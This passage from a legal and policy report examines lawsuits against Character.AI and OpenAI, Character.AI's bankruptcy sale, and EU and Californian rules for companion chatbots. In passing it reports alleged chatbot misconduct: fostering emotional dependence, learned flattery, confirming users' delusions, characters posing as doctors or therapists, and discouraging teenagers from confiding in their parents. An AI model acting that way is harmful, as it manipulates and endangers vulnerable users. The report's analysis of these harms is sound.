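The parties have not disclosed how much the families received or what share each defendant, including Google, paid. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The secrecy puts the next family to sue at a disadvantage because, unlike the company, the family does not know what the company paid before.

Google's involvement probably made the settlements more secure. Judge Conway had let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, which kept a very rich defendant in her case. Character Technologies went bankrupt nine months after the agreement, and if it still owed any of its share by then, the families would have had to claim it alongside the other creditors.

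*Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reported in June that other families had kept suing after January. Unless these families can also hold Google or the founders liable, they can now seek compensation only from a bankrupt company.

### Who gets paid in the bankruptcy?

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Three years earlier, investors had valued it at $1 billion.

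The lawsuits may have hastened Character.AI's bankruptcy, but they did not create the gap between its costs and revenue. In a court filing, the company named "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" among its problems. But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, from the chief executive's declaration, that computing cost about $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting staff and switching to cheaper models. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company itself said that the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs.

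A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer would get the app without the old debts, and people with claims against the company would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. Secured lenders are normally paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. Injured users who have not been paid a settlement usually come after that, with the ordinary creditors.

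Character.ai announced two winning bids from its bankruptcy auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company backed by a New York investment firm, bid over $32 million in "cash and other valuable consideration" for the app, the brand and the AI models. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims that Character.ai holds.

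The two bids total about $44.7 million in cash, and the debts exceed $50 million. The buyer may take over some of those debts, which could reduce the shortfall, but people with unpaid injury claims still cannot count on being paid in full. The court planned to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

### What the states wanted from the sale

States had claims against the company too. Kentucky's attorney general sued it and its founders in January 2026, and Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action in May over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor. Several other states had investigated it and tried to negotiate safety terms, but the talks failed before the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) takes this history from a notice the states filed with the court on 14 October.

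A state can generally still enforce its safety laws against a bankrupt company, but it must usually collect any fine through the bankruptcy court. The states also used the sale to press for age checks that do not rely on a birthdate the user types in, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that, by late November, 42 attorneys general opposed a sale covering more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Their most prominent objection concerned the chats, some of which were conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The sale also included risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged.

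The company's 2 December statement excludes the accounts of under-18 users and their data. This looks like a concession to the states, although the company did not describe it as one. It may cover fewer children than it appears to, because the states believe the company recorded many minors as adults. The buyer still gets the models, and Jones argues that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them. Jones points to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. The states asked the bankruptcy court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data.

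### The San Francisco cases

The largest group of private suits against OpenAI is the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. In February 2026, California's court system brought together suits from several counties, including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that this was done because the suits share questions of law and fact, chiefly whether GPT-4o was a defective product. The original petition covered eight suits, and by December Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was handling 33.

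Coordination lets one judge settle disputes that would otherwise arise 33 times, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. Each family keeps its own claim and must still prove what caused its loss. Judges in such proceedings often hold a few representative trials first, and both sides use the results to estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

The coordination order did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective, or even whether it was a product. None of the cases had reached a jury when KQED reported on them on 1 December. The rulings by Judge Seeborg and Judge Kahn in other suits against OpenAI also left the main questions open.

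The Garcia order therefore remains the fullest American ruling on a companion chatbot, and the settlement means that no appeals court will review it.

This problem could recur. A company facing many similar suits can settle those it expects to lose and fight the rest, so the published decisions may come to favour companies even if many families receive money. Coordinating the suits makes this harder. If Judge Schulman rules on whether ChatGPT is a product, his ruling will matter to every family in the proceeding, and OpenAI could not avoid it by settling with one family.

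### Suing over what OpenAI told the public

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate complaints on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that these complaints share lawyers and contain long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public and treating consumers unfairly, in breach of state consumer protection laws.

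The states have to prove that OpenAI's claims about safety were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which makes causation much easier for them. The deaths and delusions can serve as evidence that the claims were misleading. The eight states allege that OpenAI did not keep a pledge to give safety research more computing power, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A second group of claims concerns the collection of children's data without proper consent.

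The states still have to prove their claims. A court can check an age rating or a claim that a safeguard works, but it may treat a general statement that a company cares about safety as mere advertising. OpenAI's public admission in August 2025 that its safeguards weaken in long conversations suggests that earlier assurances were too strong, but it also lets OpenAI argue that it has disclosed the problem since then.

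Consumer protection laws generally allow a court to order a company to change its practices and to impose a civil penalty for each violation. In Arizona, for example, the penalty for a wilful violation can reach $10,000, so the maximum for 100,000 violations would be $1 billion. The parties are therefore likely to argue over whether one misleading statement is a single violation or a separate one for every user who relied on it. Penalties normally go to the state, so a bereaved family might receive nothing even if the case fully succeeds.

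OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and users under 18 need a parent's permission. A spokesperson added that the company wanted to work with states on "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry." An industry-wide policy makes some sense, since nine state courts could rule nine different ways and none of the rulings would bind OpenAI's competitors. But proposing one is a poor answer to a charge of deception, because every company is responsible for what it tells its own customers.

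### Did the suits make chatbots safer?

Companies have changed their products since the first suits, but they were under pressure from several directions.

| Change | Earlier lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI stops open-ended chat for under-18s (late 2025) | Garcia (October 2024) and others | Inquiry by Senate Democrats, Senate hearing, state regulators |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls (September 2025) | Raine (August 2025) | Senate hearing, press coverage |
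| OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | Raine, other private suits, Florida | Meta's settlement with the states in the same month |

Parental controls are the clearest case in which the timing suggests a lawsuit had an effect. OpenAI announced plans for them within days of the Raines' lawsuit and introduced them about a month later. The company may have been developing them already, but the lawsuit probably influenced when they appeared.

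Character.AI's limit on minors came a year after Garcia sued, which leaves more room for other explanations. CNN reported that the company made its changes "in the wake of the lawsuits", which describes the order of events but doesn't establish a cause. The company called the limit the right thing to do, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, a lawyer for a technology trade group compared the limit to the film industry's voluntary age ratings. Both have an interest in presenting the change as voluntary, and the families' lawyers have an interest in taking credit for it.

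The lawsuits partly created the political pressure. About six weeks before Character.AI announced its limit, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about her son and her case. In her prepared statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she introduced herself as the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. Several states also began their investigations after that suit, according to their bankruptcy notice. A lawsuit can influence a company by attracting attention, even if no judge orders a change.

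The best evidence would be internal documents showing why managers approved each safeguard. Families can demand such documents before trial, so the San Francisco cases may eventually reveal OpenAI's reasons. Character.AI's reasons are less likely to come out because of the settlements.

The states complain that Character.AI's limit applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it does not cover a feature called Stories. Voluntary changes are also easy to undo, and the states add that a buyer of the company could drop this one at any time. Smirks and Pangs has said in a press release that it will maintain high safety standards, but a state would find that statement much harder to enforce than a court order.

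### The social media precedent

The litigation over social media is a few years ahead of the chatbot litigation and has produced a verdict and a very large settlement. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube came from a coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles, similar to the one in San Francisco, and concerned harm to a young woman's mental health. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that other people's posts, not the platforms themselves, had addicted her, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Even a family that wins at trial may therefore wait a long time for its money.

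The states achieved more. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Levy's report for the Associated Press. Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Because Meta accepted these changes as part of the settlement, they are much better evidence that litigation can change a product than anything in the chatbot cases.

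Meta's settlement is about 350 times the combined value of the two winning bids for Character.AI's assets, so it is a poor guide to what a small chatbot company could pay. It is also an uncertain guide to what OpenAI might pay, since only nine states are suing OpenAI over these claims. The settlement took almost three years to reach after dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. At the same pace, the October 2026 suits against OpenAI would end in about August 2029, by which time the company will have replaced its current models several times.

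Meta's promises bind only Meta, because a settlement cannot impose duties on a company that did not sign it. A firm that has to follow expensive safety rules would like its rivals to follow them too, and Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. To bind the whole industry, a legislature or regulator has to write the rules.

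## What does European law demand of chatbot providers?

Two European laws now matter most for chatbots. The European Union adopted the first, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), in June 2024, four months before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. It sets industry-wide rules, which regulators enforce with orders and fines. Regulators can use the Act before anyone gets hurt, but victims receive none of the money from fines. The second, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker, but only if the product reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

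### Who must obey the AI Act, and from when

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on "providers". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A "deployer" is a business or public body that uses the system in its work, such as a clinic whose staff consult a general assistant. A person who uses a chatbot privately at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act also applies to American companies that offer their chatbots in the Union.

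In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the digital omnibus, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, but fines only since 2 August 2026 |
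| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

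The longest delays concern high-risk systems, so they make little difference to an ordinary chatbot.

### When does a chatbot manipulate someone?

Article 5 of the Act bans a few practices outright. Its first ban covers an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. A company puts it on the market, or someone uses it professionally.
2. It employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
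3. The techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the word "purposefully" more broadly than its ordinary meaning seems to allow. A system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because people reward it during training, and the ban can apply whether or not the company intended this. The ban could therefore cover flattery learned in this way.

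Several of the Commission's examples resemble the American lawsuits. They include a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour, a chatbot that promotes self-harm, and a well-being chatbot that pushes people into dangerous exercise even though its provider did not intend this.

The exceptions are also broad. The Commission would not apply the ban to manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. It would usually excuse a system that occasionally invents facts if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. It also would not blame a provider for a user's depression if it came from life events the provider could not have foreseen.

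In practice, the ban works more like a negligence rule than a flat prohibition. Regulators would have to ask what harm the provider could have foreseen and what it did to prevent it. OpenAI could cite its crisis referrals and filters, while a regulator could cite the company's August 2025 admission about long conversations. A provider could not easily excuse itself by saying that people use its chatbot in open-ended ways, because the Commission expects providers to consider foreseeable misuse before release.

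Causation is easier to establish for a European regulator than for a bereaved American family. The regulator needs to show only a plausible link between the technique, the decision and the harm, without proving why one person died, and it can act when the harm is merely likely. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. The Commission's guidelines are also non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

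### Whose vulnerability counts?

Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique.

Children clearly qualify, and the Commission notes in its guidelines that they are especially prone to forming attachments to AI systems. It is less clear which adults qualify. EU law defines disability to include long-term mental impairments, so a user with chronic schizophrenia should qualify. A healthy man who develops his first delusions over three weeks of using a chatbot may not, and a recent widow whose only vulnerability is loneliness may not either. Both may be just as easy to harm, but they would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

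The omnibus added two bans on AI systems that generate sexual images, one covering images of identifiable people who have not consented and the other covering images of children. A provider breaks these rules if it intends its system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The teenagers suing xAI over Grok make a similar complaint in an American court.

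This wording is much clearer than the ban on manipulation. A regulator can check whether a chatbot produces a forbidden image by testing it repeatedly, but has no equally simple way to check whether a month of affectionate conversation has impaired somebody's judgement.

### "You are talking to an AI"

Article 50 applies to every chatbot, however harmless. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The only exception relevant to ordinary chatbots is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

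The Commission wants companies to use that exception sparingly. Its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that users must get the notice from the start of the first interaction, in a clear and accessible form. People who open an app called ChatGPT may well know what it is, so the exception suits it much better than a companion with a human name, a photograph and a life story.

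One notice at the start can satisfy Article 50. The Article does not require reminders during long conversations, referrals to a crisis line or limits on session length. But if a companion chatbot claims to be a real woman after the notice has disappeared, a regulator could argue that its provider did not design it to keep people informed that they are talking to an AI. Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, a chatbot that displays a notice may still break the ban on manipulation if it deceives people into serious harm.

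Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. This helps people who later come across the material elsewhere, but it does little for the person using the chatbot, who already knows that an AI produced it.

### What model makers must do

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, even if another company runs the chatbot.

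Article 53 applies to every such developer that offers its model in the Union. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the file to regulators on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The information for other companies matters most for chatbot safety, because a small firm that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model can hardly guard against a weakness in long conversations if nobody has told the firm about it. Developers of most free and open-source models do not have to provide the technical file or the information for other companies.

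Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission.

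Two of the Act's definitions determine how far this helps chatbot users. A systemic risk can arise from foreseeable negative effects on public health, so a chatbot that worsened delusions in a tiny fraction of a billion users might pose one. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, which seems to include a suicide to which a chatbot contributed. The developer would still have to learn of the death and accept that its system had contributed. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies that its system did.

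Developers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a long time in a field where companies replace models every few months.

### Why most chatbots are not "high-risk"

The Act's strictest safety duties apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements before they sell it. A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and border control.

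Both routes to high-risk classification depend largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A general assistant has no specific purpose, so it is normally not classed as high-risk. Oddly, this means a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk while a chatbot that suicidal people confide in is not.

Some choices would bring a chatbot in:

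- **Treating illness.** A chatbot that its maker advertises as a treatment for depression is likely to be a medical device. If it needs an outside assessment as a device, it is also high-risk under the AI Act.
- **Reading emotions from the body.** The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. A voice companion that infers sadness from how someone speaks could be high-risk, but a chatbot that infers it from typed words would not be.
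- **Taking on a listed job.** A general assistant does not become high-risk when a student asks it for help. A company that adapts it to mark exams could make it high-risk, and would then take over the provider's duties.

The first of these gives companies a reason to describe a therapy chatbot as a "wellness" tool. One member state and many respondents to a public consultation raised this problem. In reply, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) conceded that most self-help chatbots outside medical device law do not fit any listed use. But the Commission decided to monitor them and collect more evidence before proposing a change, arguing that Article 5 may already cover the most harmful ones and that the AI notice reduces some of the risk.

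The Commission's report appeared in May 2026 but covered incidents only up to the end of May 2025. Its public consultation closed that July, before Adam Raine's parents sued in August. The Commission may still be right that companion chatbots need no special class, but it reached that view without evidence from most of the cases that make the question urgent.

The Commission can add new uses to Annex III of the AI Act only within the eight existing areas, and neither companionship nor mental health is one of them. Adding an area would require new legislation, and the Commission's first review of the areas is not due until August 2028. The Commission is also preparing guidance on the existing categories, which can clarify doubtful cases but cannot add an area. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft came out at about the same time as the omnibus.

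### Who enforces the Act?

The omnibus made a chatbot's supervision depend on who built its model. If the same company or group developed both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the chatbot for most purposes. A national authority normally supervises a companion app that runs on another company's model, unless the app belongs to a very large platform or search engine that the Commission already supervises.

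The AI Office can demand documents from providers of the chatbots it supervises, order access to their systems, inspect their premises in the Union and require them to preserve data. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding, which American states have not done with Character.AI's voluntary limit on minors. In serious cases it can restrict a chatbot or take it off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose models, including the power to evaluate them.

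Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaches of Article 50 and of the duties of model makers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for manipulation and €600 million for a missing notice. Small companies face the lower of the two figures, so a companion start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000 for the same manipulation.

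Enforcement has barely begun. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in early 2026 that nobody had announced any action under Article 5, a year after its bans took effect. One reason is that the main powers to investigate AI systems took effect only in August 2026, a year after the rules on fines. No fine over a chatbot conversation appears to have followed by early December.

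European regulators have used older laws to address chatbot harms. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age checks. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X over sexual images made with Grok under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

### A fine pays the victim nothing

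The AI Act does not entitle people harmed by a chatbot to compensation. If the AI Office found that a chatbot had manipulated a man into harming himself and fined its provider €500 million, the money would go into the EU's general budget. The man could complain to a regulator, and his complaint might start an investigation. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 leave liability for harm to other European or national laws.

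Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, and a court can order a company to stop the breach. They can obtain compensation only where another law already provides a right to it, which national law may do. In Germany, for example, someone who intentionally or negligently breaks a law meant to protect individuals must pay for the resulting damage. But a German court would first have to decide that the relevant Article of the AI Act is such a law, and the victim would still have to prove fault and causation.

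### Software becomes a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law that predates most consumer software. It gives victims a more direct claim by imposing strict liability, so they have to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link.

OpenAI argues in American courts that ChatGPT is a service. That argument would be unlikely to succeed under the directive, which defines products to include software. The preamble states that this covers AI systems and software used over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer.

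But the same passage excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the paper itself. The case closely resembles the American mushroom case.

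Chatbot companies will probably argue that harmful replies are information too. Victims would have a good argument that these replies are different because the software exists to produce them, whereas the columnist's advice was separate from the newspaper that carried it. Claims about a chatbot's memory, age checks or tendency to confirm delusions also concern how the product works rather than one mistaken sentence. No European court has yet decided this question under the new directive, and a claim over a single piece of bad medical advice would be harder to win than one over a pattern across hundreds of messages.

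A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. California's consumer expectations test is similar, but growing public awareness of chatbot flattery should weaken a claim less in Europe, because people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. Judges must also consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to learn after release. They cannot find a chatbot defective merely because a better version came out later.

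### Which harms does the directive cover?

The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user with diagnosed psychosis or depression can therefore claim compensation without a physical injury, unlike the people who sued DraftKings in New York. Loneliness, or an attachment to a chatbot that falls short of an illness, would not qualify.

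Anyone physically or psychologically injured can claim, whether or not they used the product. Someone in the position of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, would not need to have had an account. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the company's liability, but the victim's own fault may reduce or defeat a claim. These rules help only if the court accepts that a defect helped cause the death, and national law still governs much of that question.

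The directive does not cover false statements about people, because harm to reputation is neither personal injury nor damage to property or data. It therefore would not have helped the Munich publishers who sued Google.

National law also sets how much a family receives for grief. German courts start from about €10,000 for each close relative, with financial losses such as maintenance compensated separately. The directive improves a family's chance of winning but does not raise the amount for grief, and few lawyers would sue OpenAI for that amount alone.

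### The maker stays responsible for updates

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. That defence made sense for a lawnmower, but not for a chatbot that its developer keeps changing after the sale.

The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Suppose a company launches a safe chatbot in January 2027, makes it more flattering in May and learns in June that the chatbot is confirming users' delusions. The company cannot defend itself by showing that the January version was safe. If it does nothing after June, the lack of a fix may itself make the product defective.

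A manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may limit this defence in some circumstances. For chatbots, the defence weakens as research accumulates, and a company that can still update its product cannot rely on what scientists knew at launch.

Updates also make it harder to determine whether the directive covers a chatbot. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but under the preamble, software that is substantially modified counts as newly available from that point. A new model would probably count as a substantial modification, while a small correction to the hidden instructions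 probably would not. Early cases may depend on which version a user was talking to on a particular day.

### Evidence and presumptions

European courts generally give a claimant much less access to an opponent's files than American courts do, but the directive narrows this gap. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. For a chatbot, this could include safety tests, records of changes to the model and internal warnings. The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Companies can also ask for relevant evidence from the claimant, which might include medical records or conversations with other chatbots.

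The claimant normally has to prove the whole case, but in five situations the court must presume part of it unless the company proves otherwise.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The provider withholds tests of the version the user had |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The chatbot unlawfully exploited a child's vulnerability |
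| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | A crisis feature shows an error instead of a hotline |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | A chatbot that affirms delusions, and a user whose delusions grew worse |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Proof would require explaining the model's inner workings |

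The AI Act gives a victim no money, but under the presumption about safety rules, a provider's breach of the Act may help the victim win a product liability case. The presumption should work best for Article 5, whose purpose is to prevent significant harm. It is less certain for the AI notice, because a judge may see that as a rule about honesty rather than safety. A missing technical file under Article 53 seems too remote from a death to trigger the presumption. A finding by the AI Office would be valuable evidence, but the claimant need not wait for one.

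Causation remains the hardest part to prove, even with the presumptions. A court might accept that worsening delusions are a typical result of a chatbot confirming them. But suicide has so many causes that a judge could easily refuse to call it a typical result of any chatbot defect, and existing research would not settle the matter.

The presumption for excessively difficult cases may therefore help bereaved families most. The preamble gives two examples of causal links that are difficult to prove: a link between a medicine and the start of an illness, and a link that would require the claimant to explain how an AI system works internally. In a suicide case, the dead person's state of mind is usually harder to explain than the AI system. Companies may argue that this is an ordinary problem of proof, unrelated to technology. But the directive mentions technical and scientific complexity as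 particular but not exclusive reasons for difficulty, and its medicine example suggests that uncertainty about human health can count.

If the presumption applies, a family must show that causation is likely. This is close to the usual American standard, but it would be a large change in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact rather than merely find it probable.

### If the maker is outside the EU

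A victim can still sue an American manufacturer directly, but may have to take the European judgment to an American court to collect the money. The directive therefore also makes certain European companies liable. The most useful one for a victim is the importer, the business that brings the product onto the EU market. The manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union, if it has one, is liable too.

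For a chatbot, the importer might be the manufacturer's European subsidiary. OpenAI serves European customers through an Irish company, which would be an obvious defendant. The maker of a small companion app may have no European office. In that case, the victim can ask a distributor to name either a liable company in the Union or the distributor's own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to answer within a month. An app store might count as a distributor, though it would probably dispute this. An online marketplace can be liable in the same way, but only if it makes consumers believe that it, or a trader under its control, is the seller.

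The developer of a defective model can be liable too, as the maker of a component. If several companies are responsible, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This would matter if a company like Character Technologies went bankrupt while the firm that supplied its model could still pay. A business that only uses a chatbot in its own work is not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies the product and then supplies it to others.

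### Has each country passed its own law?

A directive, unlike a regulation such as the AI Act, takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. They may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it, so claims should be broadly similar across the Union.

Missing the deadline would hurt victims, because a private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite a statute that plainly conflicts with it. A victim might then have to seek compensation from the government that failed to act. A victim's options therefore depend on whether their own country's law is in force.

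### The law that the EU abandoned

The Commission had planned another directive for people harmed through someone's fault. It proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with the new product liability rules. The proposal would have helped claimants in two ways:

- A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system.
- If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, the court could have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

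In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, a week after publishing guidelines on Article 5 that still mentioned it. In its work programme, the Commission gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" among the lawmakers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each country would have implemented it differently. Opponents also considered the proposal premature because the AI Act and the new product liability rules had not yet taken full effect.

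Axel Voss, the German politician who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups argued that victims would face different national rules on fault and would struggle to prove what had happened inside an AI system. A study for the Parliament had suggested turning the proposal into a directly binding regulation on software liability. Such a regulation would have answered Virkkunen's objection, but it would not have made the governments more likely to agree.

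Most chatbot victims lose less than this dispute suggests. The right to evidence would have covered only high-risk systems, a class that excludes most chatbots. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only where the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. It would also have covered causation only up to the chatbot's output, whereas the main dispute in a suicide case is whether that output led to the death. The Product Liability Directive goes further on all of these points.

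The withdrawal matters more to people with no product claim. A patient might want to sue a clinic that carelessly used a general chatbot to answer people in crisis, but the clinic did not make the product. If a chatbot falsely calls a man a criminal, the directive does not cover the damage he suffers. Both must still rely on the fault rules of whichever country's law applies.

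## Do disclosure rules change what users and companies do?

In 2025 New York and California passed two of the first American laws on companion chatbots, and both rely heavily on disclosure. Disclosure rules differ in who receives the information. Notices go to users, usually on screen during a conversation, while reports go to a public body. Published information is open to everyone, though its main readers are likely to be journalists, researchers and lawyers.

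A notice protects users only if it changes what they do. A report is useful only if an official has the skill and power to act on it. Publication works only if companies fear what outsiders might do with the information.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, uses all three kinds. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can talk only about the game. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general assistants too, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker advertises it.

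The provider, which the statute calls an "operator", has these duties:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the provider must display a clear notice that it is not one.
- The provider must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts. Without a protocol, it may not let the chatbot talk to anyone. It must publish details of the protocol on its website.
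- If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.
- It must tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- From 1 July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the provider's protocols on suicidal thoughts. It may not identify users, and the office must post the data online.

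An adult who opens ChatGPT may never see the AI notice, because a reasonable person would know that ChatGPT is an AI. The reminders apply only if the provider knows that the user is a minor, which gives providers a reason not to check users' ages.

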